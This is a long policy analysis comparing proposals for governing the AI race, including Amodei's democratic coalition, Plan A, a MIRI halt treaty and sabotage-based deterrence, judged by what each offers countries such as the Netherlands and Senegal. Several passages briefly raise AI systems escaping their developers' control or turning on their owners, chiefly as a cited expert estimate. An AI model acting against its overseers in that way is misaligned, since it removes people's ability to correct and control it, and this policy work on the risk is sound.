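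Amodei wrote more about danger in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) than he had before. He imagines AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. If one country's military controlled it and other countries had nothing comparable, he writes, the result would resemble a war between humans and mice. The comparison applies whichever country has the AI, so it should worry America's allies as well as its enemies.

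Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second among those who might misuse AI to seize power, behind only the Chinese Communist Party. But he mainly fears that they would use it against their own citizens. His rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This might stop an American government from spying on Americans, but it is much less clear how it would protect the citizens of allies such as Canada.

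Amodei's tone towards autocracies is harsher than Aschenbrenner's. Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to disrupt autocracies "from the inside", and raises the possibility that autocracy will become an unacceptable form of government. Aschenbrenner would promise a defeated China that America would leave its affairs alone. The rulers of Vietnam or Saudi Arabia would probably find Aschenbrenner's offer easier to accept, even though he is more open about using force.

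Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), gives his most detailed terms. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit other countries that were prepared to meet its standards. He hopes that the whole world would eventually join. Members would have to:

- deny chips and chipmaking equipment to adversaries
- coordinate their rules on AI's biological, cyber and autonomy risks
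- reject AI-powered repression, and adopt safeguards against it at home

In exchange, members could get chips and chipmaking equipment freely from one another. They would use AI to defend each other, which includes producing enough drones, cyberdefences and classified computing power, and they would gather intelligence jointly. They would also work together to approve AI-designed drugs faster and cushion job losses. Amodei wants membership to become steadily more attractive relative to exclusion. He says only that coordination "could help" bring the benefits to developing countries.

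Taken literally, the entry test would exclude the United States for now. The safeguards Amodei has in mind include a ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement and an end to government purchases of bulk personal data from private companies, both of which he lists as reforms America still has to make. An ally with stricter privacy laws could fairly ask who would judge whether the United States had passed.

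Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", but the companies that build the most capable models are mostly American, so they fall under America's affairs. Germany would have no vote on whether one of them could let its AI design its own successor. At most, a German regulator could keep the finished model off the German market. Amodei's plan for regulation at home has a similar limit, because it only lets the government block or reverse a model's deployment. In *AI 2027*, Britain learns that such a rule does little while a company is using its best model internally.

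### What is on offer, item by item

| | *Situational Awareness*: inner group | *Situational Awareness*: outer group | Amodei's coalition, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Britain, Japan, South Korea, NATO, other core democracies | Any state that accepts the terms | Democracies first, then others that meet its standards |
| Contribution | Talent, chips, industry | No superintelligence project; limits on AI use | Chip embargo, shared safety rules, civil-liberties safeguards |
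| Security | No use against each other | No offensive use against them | Mutual defence |
| Model access | Unstated | Unspecified "peaceful benefits" | AI for defence; otherwise unstated |
| Compute | Pooled, with new clusters in America | Unstated | Free exchange of chips and equipment |
| Money | Unstated | Unstated | Coordinated economic policy, no stated transfers |
| Decisions | Perhaps a veto on offensive use | America leads | Each state governs itself |
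| If a state refuses | Unstated | American enforcement | No chips and fewer benefits |

Amodei's offer on compute is the most concrete item in the table, though "share" seems to mean trade without export restrictions. A member would still have to pay for its chips, find the electricity to run them and wait in line behind much richer American companies.

Chips would also not guarantee access to the best models. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), an American order barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the day after Amodei published his June essay. His plan leaves each member in charge of its own export rules, so it might not have prevented the order.

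The biggest omission in these plans is financial, as neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner suggests a figure for an ally's share of the economic gains. Amodei thinks that AI might raise economic growth to between 10 and 20 per cent a year. At 15 per cent an economy would quadruple in ten years, while at 2 per cent it would grow by about a fifth. He suggests paying for a basic income through taxes on AI companies or on capital gains, but the taxes American companies pay at home go to the American government. Aschenbrenner similarly expects the leaders' economies to "trounce" those behind within a decade. With differences this large, the size of an ally's share could matter more than anything else in the agreement.

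### Does the argument for a coalition work?

Both plans depend on the claims that America needs a coalition to win, that it will share the benefits once it has won, and that the prospect of a share will keep other countries from racing.

Aschenbrenner supports the claim about winning by arguing that China could catch up. It can make chips good enough for large training runs, and in the past decade it has added about as much electricity capacity as America has in total. It could also steal the algorithms. But his main remedies, better security at American laboratories and a huge building programme on American soil, mostly don't need a coalition. He does show that America needs allied talent and products, but it may be able to hire the talent and buy the products without giving allied governments a say.

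Amodei thinks that chips and chipmaking tools are the greatest bottleneck in AI, and that China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity. The embargo he proposes on these goods would fail if another supplier filled the gap, so the US needs the cooperation of countries such as the Netherlands and Japan. Anthropic had already argued for democratic control of the supply chain in its statement on the 2025 Paris AI summit. If Amodei is right, the supplying countries have bargaining power, but only while the race lasts and China still can't make the goods itself. He asks them to join the embargo but doesn't discuss what they might demand in return.

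The claim that the winner will share the benefits is weaker. Aschenbrenner's main reason for making China an offer is to avoid a standoff or a last desperate attempt at sabotage. That gives America a motive to be generous to countries that can hurt it, for as long as they can. Denmark poses no such threat, so it would depend on American goodwill, or on America's wish to look trustworthy to others. In Amodei's plan, the benefits attract new members, so the coalition has a good reason to keep sharing them until it needs no more members. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei offers much evidence on whether a leader would keep its word after that.

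The size of the share needed to keep a country from racing depends on its chance of winning and its trust in the leader. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a country and losing is worth nothing. A country with a 5 per cent chance of winning should accept any secure offer worth more than 5. If it thinks the leader has only a 40 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the offer has to be worth more than 12.5. A rival with a 40 per cent chance of winning would want more than 40 even if it trusted the leader completely.

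These invented numbers help explain why Aschenbrenner would delay the offer to China. Once China is clearly losing, it has less chance of winning and would accept a smaller offer, but by then the race is nearly over. Sharing fairly little might persuade Canada or Brazil never to start, if they trusted the leader. Sharing would do little to stop China, the one rival both authors worry about.

The nuclear precedent also has limits. Under Atoms for Peace, countries accepted inspections and limits on weapons in exchange for civilian technology, as *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* explains. America used its large technical lead to make binding commitments of its own. Most countries never built a bomb, but help meant for peaceful use shortened India's route to one. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from America.

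AI makes this problem worse. Inspectors can measure nuclear fuel and check whether any is missing, but the peaceful and military abilities of a model that can do biology or write software are much harder to separate, because they are often the same abilities. A cautious leader might therefore share new medicines and a restricted model but keep the full system for itself. "Peaceful benefits" would then mean whatever the leader considered safe to share, and other countries would have little basis for complaint if it later shared less.

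Aschenbrenner distrusts arms control for AI. He argues that an agreement between close rivals would soon collapse, because a lead of a few months could decide everything and a country could gain that lead by cheating. Nuclear agreements are more stable because secretly building a few more warheads gains little when each side has thousands. He thinks his own arrangement could last because America would be far ahead and could enforce the rules. That may be true, but then much of the stability he attributes to shared benefits would come from American force. America could punish a country that restarted its project, but no one could punish America if it stopped sharing the benefits.

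### The critics

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that by describing AI as a matter of American national security in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner helps create the dangerous race he claims only to predict. The critique draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why governments in the 20th century failed to remove threats to all of humanity. Sears found that appeals to protect the nation, usually by military means, tended to prevail over appeals to protect everyone.

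How a plan frames the danger also affects what allies can ask for. Japan matters for its chip industry and perhaps its military bases if the danger is that China gets superintelligence first. But if the danger is that anyone builds a superintelligence they can't control, Japan has as much at stake as America and therefore a strong claim to a vote.

Aschenbrenner replies that his main claim is descriptive. He says governments will see superintelligence as a military matter whether or not he says so, and the alternative to a government project is to leave superintelligence with private companies that have poor security. This is a reasonable defence of his prediction that Washington will get involved, but it doesn't cover the coalition, which he presents as something America should build. Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that no coordinated coalition of the kind Aschenbrenner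 had in mind had appeared by May 2026.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that no one can win the race to AGI, and that pursuing it through a US-led coalition is against America's own interests, regardless of the ethics. If no one knows how to control AGI, everyone loses when any country builds it, so allies who helped America build it first would have contributed to their own defeat.

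Aschenbrenner takes the risk seriously, and argues that a large lead is the best protection against it. With a lead of only two months, America would race ahead for fear of China. With two years, it could use part of the lead to make sure its systems were safe, for example by delaying for six months. He considers an early safety treaty with China fanciful. His argument has some force if China would refuse to stop, but he assumes that America would actually use its lead to be cautious. Allies would want a say in that decision, and he doesn't clearly give them one.

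Other critics focus on Amodei's division of the world into democracies and autocracies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls his plan Cold War logic. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, calls the division "shockingly simplistic" and accuses the United States of having just invaded one sovereign country while trying to starve another. The plan poses a problem for allies whatever one thinks of the magazine's politics, because they would be trusting America's conduct under every future president, and a democracy can still coerce its neighbours.

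In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) welcomes Amodei's call for governments to be able to block dangerous models, but doubts that rules designed to exclude some countries will win the wider cooperation that safety needs. Amodei can reply that his coalition is open to any country that meets its standards. This reply answers the complaint about permanent exclusion, but it is less persuasive to a government that had no part in writing the standards, particularly if joining means giving up trade with China.

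Aschenbrenner, Amodei and their critics agree that a close race is dangerous. Aschenbrenner and Amodei conclude that the democracies need a long lead so that they have time to be careful. Neither weighs the drawback for allies, which is that the further ahead America gets, the less it needs Dutch machines, British researchers or anyone else's consent.

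## What becomes of other states when the United States and China restrain each other?

If the United States and China restrained each other, neither would get so far ahead that it could ignore everyone else. Three texts describe how this might happen. In all three, other countries are safer than they would be in a race, but most have no real say. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* offers them good AI models and some of the wealth. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, would stop advanced AI everywhere and penalise countries that refuse to join. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on threats of sabotage, which only a few states can make.

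### How Plan A would work

Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others at the AI Futures Project want to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they would slow research, make AI companies more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of Plan A, explains the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It assumes that America makes only good decisions, while other countries behave realistically and cheat when that benefits them. In the late 2020s the American government realises that it can't slow down alone without giving China the lead, so it proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. An enforced tie suits China, which shares some of America's fears and is losing the race.

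Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. They start with new chips. Only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so the two governments order these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors to check. Then they look for existing chips. The biggest datacentres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records lead to most of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Finally, the two powers move the chips to licensed datacentres, where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing.

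Training then resumes under a limit on AI capability, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe. By the project's calculations, anyone cheating with the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence first.

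Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this still takes a lot of trust. Each side has to rely on the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the other's first declaration of its chips, and the project concedes in its own assessment that many of the necessary systems don't exist yet. A third country with no inspectors in the licensed datacentres would be worse off than either superpower, because it would have to believe what Washington and Beijing told it.

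### What other countries get from it

Plan A needs other countries' chips to be declared from the start. Friedman notes that it calls for declarations covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute. If 20 per cent of that compute were outside America and China, as in *AI 2027*, nearly all of that share would have to be declared too. Yet in Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, the two powers bring in the other countries only "at some point", after making the rules. He also says the chip companies and factories are in America, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The deal could not work without Taiwan's factories, but he takes Taiwan's obedience for granted.

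Alexander calls the other countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They agree to follow the rules, and they receive datacentres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the future wealth. He says none of this is strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI, but he considers it a nice gesture. These are his own opinions. Kokotajlo sounds more inclusive in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The deal he describes begins with two countries but ultimately includes every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain. Each government regulates its own companies, and everyone can check what the others are doing.

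By Kokotajlo's test, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would get into the deal because of what they make. Kenya and Peru make nothing the deal needs, so they would presumably be observers at best.

Plan A gives other states more access to AI than either of the American-led coalitions does. The models that companies train under the deal are available to everyone in the world. Companies must also publish their algorithms and training methods, so a French or Indian company could learn how the best American model works. Kokotajlo therefore expects companies in other countries to catch up, since nobody would be allowed to race ahead by automating AI research.

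Plan A limits other states' access to advanced AI. Companies keep their model weights private, and a passage of the plan quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives "limiting countries' AI capabilities" as one of the reasons. The publicly released models should also be bad at AI research. Even after reading the full recipe for a frontier model, a Brazilian company would need a licence to buy the chips.

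The plan is vaguer about money. Americans receive a "citizen's dividend", which Alexander puts at $25,000 per person a year when it begins in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. He gives no figure for foreigners. But 1 per cent of the 2035 dividend would be $16,000, more than the present income per head of most countries, so even a small share could end poverty.

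The plan would not keep countries equal, though. It lets economies double in size every year, up to a cap. If America and China did that for five years while another country grew by 10 per cent a year, the ratio of each of their economies to that country's would grow about twentyfold. Growth this fast takes place only in special economic zones. Alexander says all parties would monitor these zones, but he doesn't say what the observers could do about a violation.

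If the deal collapsed, both superpowers could race much faster than before, because they would have built many more chips in the meantime. The plan therefore puts each side's new datacentres within easy reach of its rival, with China building in Canada and America building in Mongolia. The hosts receive payments, jobs and a share in the AI economy. After a collapse, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese datacentres, and China would destroy its chips before they arrived. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

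This resembles the fictional Verania, which lived well on rent from American datacentres, except that here the superpowers choose the host because it is easy to invade. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a critic, Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese datacentres on those terms. Mowshowitz replies that this isn't an especially hard part of the problem if the economics work out. He may be right about the voters, since the rent could be enormous. But Mongolia borders only Russia and China, and it is hard to see how it could stop Chinese troops from entering if it disagreed with Beijing about whether the deal was over.

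Countries that host datacentres might also bargain for a kill switch. Kokotajlo mentions that each superpower could hold one for the other's new datacentres, and Forethought has suggested that middle powers demand them for American datacentres in return for supplying chips. A host such as Canada would be in a good position to ask for one, since it would control the land and the electricity supply.

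### Who decides in Plan A

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the plan's fullest example of a dispute. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AIs that keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think it's fine, but American regulators think it's dangerous. The President calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten each other and yell until Xi agrees to ban the method if America does too. More generally, countries ban whatever "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers unsafe.

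How much influence this gives other countries depends on whether the two superpowers agree. Suppose America and China each had 40 per cent of the influence and everyone else had 20. Together the two could outvote everyone else, but when they disagreed, the other countries would decide. According to the critique, neither superpower would want to give other countries the deciding vote, and China in particular would object to being outvoted by a group of democracies. The telephone call supports this strong objection, because only two people decide what to do about the discovery, even though companies and nonprofits all over the world discuss it in public.

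The critique also questions whether any government would sign a deal that let a rival wreck its economy but had no procedure for settling smaller disputes. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly accept a better idea, and thought even this loose arrangement was a big improvement on the status quo.

A commenter on the critique argued that any plan to spread power widely has a nearly identical version that keeps power with whoever carries it out, and that they would always be better off choosing that version. This should worry other countries more than the critique itself, because America and China could keep the inspections and drop the sharing. Plan A's author had already conceded that the two governments might start the plan and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but replied that every other plan has the same weakness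 and that Plan A at least puts frontier AI in the hands of more companies and countries.

That protection would be real once companies in Seoul or Paris had caught up, but fairly weak before then. Kokotajlo does give a reason to expect America to stick to the slowdown itself. He says nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on their owner, whereas he thinks AI more likely than not would under current conditions. America would therefore be slowing down for its own sake, and other states would have to rely on its generosity for the datacentres and the money but not for the slowdown.

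### The MIRI draft

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI would go further than Plan A. They think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could well kill everyone, and that even a 10 per cent chance is unacceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which might take decades. The AI Futures Project has some sympathy with this approach but fears that a full stop would break down within about a decade and restart the race. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Mowshowitz, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development.

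Scher and colleagues take other countries' abilities more seriously than Alexander does. They estimate that if America stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If America and China both stopped but nobody else did, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. So the halt has to apply everywhere, and the main duties are:

- No one may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 needed.
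- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring.
- No one may keep computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments restrict research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier to hide.

These limits would reach well beyond the big AI companies. A university in Nairobi with 20 H100s would have to move them to a monitored site, and Mistral in France could not train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. Both could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement gives up beneficial capabilities. A poor country would lose whatever growth better AI might have brought, perhaps for decades, but rich countries also wouldn't pull ahead of it by doubling their economies every year.

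Intelligence agencies and police from member countries would search for chips using sales records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, and could make challenge inspections where they suspected cheating. The draft supports information gathering by all members, but gives special consideration to American and Chinese efforts to check that everyone complies. Both countries would therefore probably watch a Polish datacentre closely.

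America and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect it may add states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", which could describe Russia, the Netherlands or Japan. Taiwan has more leverage over AI chips than any of them, but China doesn't recognise it as a state, so it would be the least likely of the four to get a seat.

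Countries that join the agreement could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refuse would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and possibly sanctions and visa bans. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt its project. These measures would in practice extend the agreement to countries that never signed it, although international law normally binds states only to treaties they have joined.

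### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that rivals can restrain each other without signing an agreement. If one state tried to gain control of the world through AI, the others would be in danger whether it succeeded or lost control of its system, so they would have good reason to stop it. They could spy on the project, use cyberattacks to ruin its training runs, or bomb its datacentres as a last resort. Each state knows this, so none makes the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

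"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that something like MAIM already exists and that governments should make it more stable. It says states should agree on which acts of sabotage would answer which provocations, build datacentres far from cities, and perhaps allow inspections. Mowshowitz describes Plan A's compute destruction as a version of MAIM, though under Plan A the superpowers agree on the targets in advance and put some of them in Canada and Mongolia.

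Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write mainly about the United States and its rivals, above all China. They don't propose paying other countries, sharing models with them or consulting them. They treat Taiwan chiefly as a weak point in America's chip supply, which they say America should fix by making more chips at home. That would be prudent for America, but it would take away much of Taiwan's bargaining power. Another of the paper's main proposals is to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states by tracking chips and guarding model weights. Countries that buy chips would have to accept the tracking.

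A country that can't sabotage AI projects itself still benefits when others can. If Chinese hackers stop an American company from achieving world domination, Denmark is safer too, without having done anything. But Denmark can't choose when the threat applies. If Washington and Beijing agreed to tolerate each other's projects, nobody would deter either of them on Denmark's behalf. Britain, France, Russia and Israel have capable cyber forces and might be able to make threats of their own.

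The threat also applies to anyone else who gets close to superintelligence. Both superpowers could sabotage a French project. Datacentres in third countries could also be attacked. In the AI Futures Project's second story, Iranian drones hit an American company's site in the Emirates. Moving datacentres far from cities would protect people who live nearby, but an American company might move them to a desert in another country.

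### The four questions

| | Plan A | MIRI draft | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the country safe? | Safer while the deal lasts; datacentre hosts are exposed if it fails | Safer from superintelligence; countries that refuse to join may face sanctions or disruption | Safer from one state's dominance while sabotage works; datacentres are targets |
| Can it use the best AI? | Yes, below the shared limit and without the weights | Yes, but new models stay small | Unstated |
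| Does it share in the gains? | Yes, by an unstated amount | Some infrastructure; no stated payments | Unstated |
| Does it have a say? | In proportion to its clout | If the Executive Council admits it | If it can threaten sabotage |

### Is a deal between two powers good enough?

The main argument for a deal between two governments is speed. Scher and colleagues want to limit the number of parties whose consent is needed to change the rules, so that the agreement can keep up with the technology. If each government has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a given change, whatever the others do, two governments will both accept it 81 per cent of the time. Ten will all accept it about 35 per cent of the time, and the 193 members of the United Nations practically never will. All 193 met in Geneva in July 2026 for a dialogue that Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*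 (2026) describes as the first AI forum to include all of them, but the dialogue did not require them to agree on anything.

This is a good argument against giving every country a veto, but a weaker one against giving every country a vote, because a majority can overrule the countries that disagree.

The case for giving other states a vote is that the two powers would be risking everyone's lives. Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if the world follows Plan A, and compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Most of the people exposed to that risk would live in countries with no say in whether to take it. The MIRI draft would put their lives at less risk, but it would restrict which computers their universities may own and which research they may do.

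Kokotajlo answers that every alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues say that their council reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", that it can admit new members, and that other countries will want to join once they understand the danger. Both compare the deal with a race. A country like Peru would have no vote in either case, and a race might well kill its people, so the deal is clearly better for it. But this comparison doesn't show that a deal with more voters would fail.

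Joining an agreement can also give a state less influence than it appears to. Alexander cites the nuclear agreement with Iran as one that barely lasted two years. Britain, France and Germany were parties to it, but they couldn't keep the United States from leaving.

The two superpowers might do more for other countries by giving them a narrower power, which would let a majority of the other members block any increase in the limit on AI capability. Raising the limit would put everyone's lives at new risk, so it would need wider consent, but the United States and China could still lower it quickly on their own in an emergency. The AI Futures Project would worry about the delays, since it thinks the deal becomes more likely to collapse the longer it takes, and hidden projects would have more time to catch up. The vote might be the best bargaining position that a country with no chips, datacentres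 or hackers ever has, and some governments would demand money for theirs.

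## How does the outcome change when the speed of progress and the size of the lead vary?

Each story and plan so far assumes one speed of AI progress and one size of lead. Three sets of alternative futures vary these assumptions. In all three, other countries depend most on the leader when it is far ahead and nobody can copy its systems. A small lead gives them more choice but still leaves them at risk from criminals and hostile neighbours, who get the same AI.

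### Carnegie's matrix

Sam Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, writing with Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, sorts possible futures by two variables. One is the speed of progress at the frontier. The other is the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the top systems are than free or inexpensive substitutes. Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap, and the names of the other three worlds suggest this layout:

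| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| Slow progress | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

The gap between American and Chinese models is modest for now. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, and most Chinese companies let anyone download their best models for free. A country that relied on a Chinese model would therefore be roughly half a year behind.

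The speed of progress and the size of the lead are linked. Winter-Levy acknowledges that training on ever more compute could both speed up progress and favour the leading country. The same delay also leaves followers further behind when progress is faster. If progress sped up tenfold, the makers of cheap alternatives would have to cut their delay from six and a half months to about 20 days to keep the gap the same. Transform or Die therefore requires copying to become much faster than it is today.

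The gap also depends on the task, so one country could face a small gap in its tax office and a large one in its army. Once a free model translates tax forms well, a better one adds little, but a country's cyberdefences may have to match the best attacker in the world.

The Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses similar variables. It was written by Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who used to build AI systems for the American government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Each question has two answers, which gives eight possible worlds. AI could improve quickly and then level off, so levelling off isn't quite the same as slow progress, but the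 two sets of variables overlap enough to compare. The essay is advice to Washington, so it mostly covers how America should treat other countries and only indirectly how those countries would fare.

### Fast progress and a large gap

Chokepoint World is the future that believers in AGI expect. One company or a small group of companies builds advanced systems that outsiders can't easily recreate. This requires that extra compute keeps producing large gains, that companies keep their methods secret and prevent distillation (training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one), and that the United States stays ahead in chips, partly through export controls. The gap between American and Chinese systems then widens quickly.

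America would have both the means and a motive to keep the best systems to itself, as it briefly did in June 2026. Part of the motive, according to AI Frontiers, is that a government that expects AI to decide wars will guard its systems even from third countries, to keep them out of its rival's reach. Winter-Levy expects allies to lobby for tiered access, at least for their government agencies, while the public loses access to the most powerful models. The winners are the United States and the countries whose products it needs. The advice to everyone else is to find a position in the supply chain, or some other interdependence, that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

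For Sullivan and Feldman, what America needs from its allies depends on whether China is racing. If it is, America should tighten export controls on every layer of the chip supply chain, and it needs allies to stop buyers from evading them. If it isn't, America may end up as the sole leader, which would make many other countries uneasy. Sullivan and Feldman would then give allies and partners secure access to AI while preventing its uncontrolled spread. They compare winning other countries' trust to the task America faced in 1945, but think it would be far harder now.

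A long lead makes America restrictive in Winter-Levy's text and generous in Sullivan and Feldman's. This is partly because the first describes what America would have an incentive to do, while the second describes what it ought to do. A cautious ally would plan for America to follow its incentives.

### The other three worlds

If progress is slow but the lead is large, the leader can still withhold its best systems, though it has less reason to be alarmed about who else has them. Governments have time to negotiate the terms of access, which is presumably why Carnegie calls this world Tiered Access. Trusted allies would do well, and other countries would have to settle for weaker models. A sensible government would try to get lasting terms in writing before its hospitals and ministries came to depend on a foreign system.

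The outcome for partners also depends on whether China is racing. If it isn't, Sullivan and Feldman would welcome partners into America's AI ecosystem but keep the critical parts in the US. If it is, they want to get American and allied systems into wide use early, "building familiarity and dependence" before Chinese alternatives take hold. Competition might get a country a better price, but the discount would be meant to make it hard to switch away later. Chatham House adds that countries that align with a superpower may have to adopt its standards, regulations and values even when these conflict with what their own people want.

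When progress is fast and the lead is small, nobody can shut a country out. Its outcome depends on how quickly its companies, schools and ministries can reorganise around machines that keep improving. The scenario's name, Transform or Die, suggests a heavy penalty for failure. Countries with capable governments and plenty of electricity would have an advantage. In countries that adapt more slowly, foreign competitors could undercut one industry after another.

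Sullivan and Feldman emphasise the danger more, since attackers would have the same AI as defenders. They want America to strengthen its biosecurity, cyberdefences and infrastructure, and to work with allies and China to keep the technology away from rogue states and non-state groups. A small country would need the same protection but have a much smaller budget for it.

Chokepoints would still have value if models were free, because a copied model needs chips to run on. Sullivan and Feldman note that software may be easy to reproduce while the hardware, infrastructure and skilled people behind it are not. This supports Winter-Levy's view that leverage over the supply chain is valuable in almost every future.

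If progress is slow and models are cheap to copy, AI would resemble many earlier technologies. Sullivan and Feldman compare this world to the contest over 5G mobile networks, in which deployment and scale mattered most, and they expect open-source models to dominate if China isn't racing. Under Adopt for Advantage, countries that put AI to good use would benefit, while any that had spent billions on a national frontier model would lose out because a free one would soon match it. The Foundation for American Innovation argues more generally that middle powers should put adoption first, since they don't need to win a race they were never going to win.

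Kazakhstan is already trying to deal with both superpowers. According to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, Kazakhstan's AI minister visited Washington in June to join Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. Three weeks later he went to Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. It has signed an investment deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion and attracted record Chinese investment in 2025. But the US State Department says a country can't be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while taking a substantive part in rival initiatives. A leading state may be able to punish a country for using cheap alternatives, even when they are good.

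Slow progress also has dangers. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes the outcome as harder to predict if AI levels off before it can automate AI research, because no single factor would then decide it. Weaker AI might still undermine nuclear deterrence or manipulate people on a large scale. If companies based in a superpower automated much of a middle power's economy, the middle power would lose diplomatic weight.

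Since no government knows which world it will get, Winter-Levy recommends policies that work in several. Winter-Levy puts chokepoints first because they help most in the worlds where middle powers have the most to lose. Where the right choice isn't clear, governments should keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the most dangerous futures. They should also be willing to make some big bets, like Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in electric vehicle infrastructure in the 2010s, both of which paid off well.

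Winners like Taiwan are easy to pick in hindsight, and a fair test would also count the countries that backed the wrong industry. Taiwan had decades to build its position. If Chokepoint World arrived in two or three years, a country without a chokepoint could hardly create one in time, so the advice is most useful to countries that already have one.

### The Netherlands and Senegal

The Netherlands and Senegal have different prospects in each of Carnegie's four worlds, though the size of the difference varies. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, while Senegal makes nothing the AI industry depends on.

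In Chokepoint World, the Dutch government can ask for guaranteed access to the best American model in return for ASML's machines. But withholding the machines would work slowly, because it would only reduce the supply of new chips over the following years, while existing datacentres kept running. If AI improved fast enough, the leader could finish the race on chips it already had, so the Dutch would do best to bargain early.

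If the Netherlands helps America keep chipmaking machines out of China, it weakens the only other country that could sell it a comparable AI model. The embargo would thus help create the large American lead that makes the Netherlands dependent on American goodwill.

Senegal has nothing to withhold in Chokepoint World. Its people might be able to use an older public model, and its government could get something better only as a favour or by aligning closely with Washington.

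In Tiered Access, slow progress makes the Dutch threat more credible because America would need new machines for many years, but it also gives America time to develop a substitute. As a NATO ally and an essential supplier, the Netherlands would probably get into the top tier. Senegal would start in a low tier, but America might make it a better offer if China were competing for its business. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that the Development Finance Corporation, an American government lender, could fund AI systems in places that the market won't serve. Senegal could then play the two superpowers against each other, as Kazakhstan does.

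In Transform or Die, the Netherlands and Senegal can both get nearly the best AI available. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, would have more orders than it could fill because everyone would want chips. The Netherlands also has well-funded schools and ministries to manage the change, but many Dutch office jobs would be at risk. Senegal's fate is harder to predict in this scenario than in any other. It has fewer office jobs at risk and much to gain from a free AI doctor that speaks Wolof, but it would quickly need electricity, computers and trained staff. It would also face the same AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks as the Netherlands, with far less money for defence.

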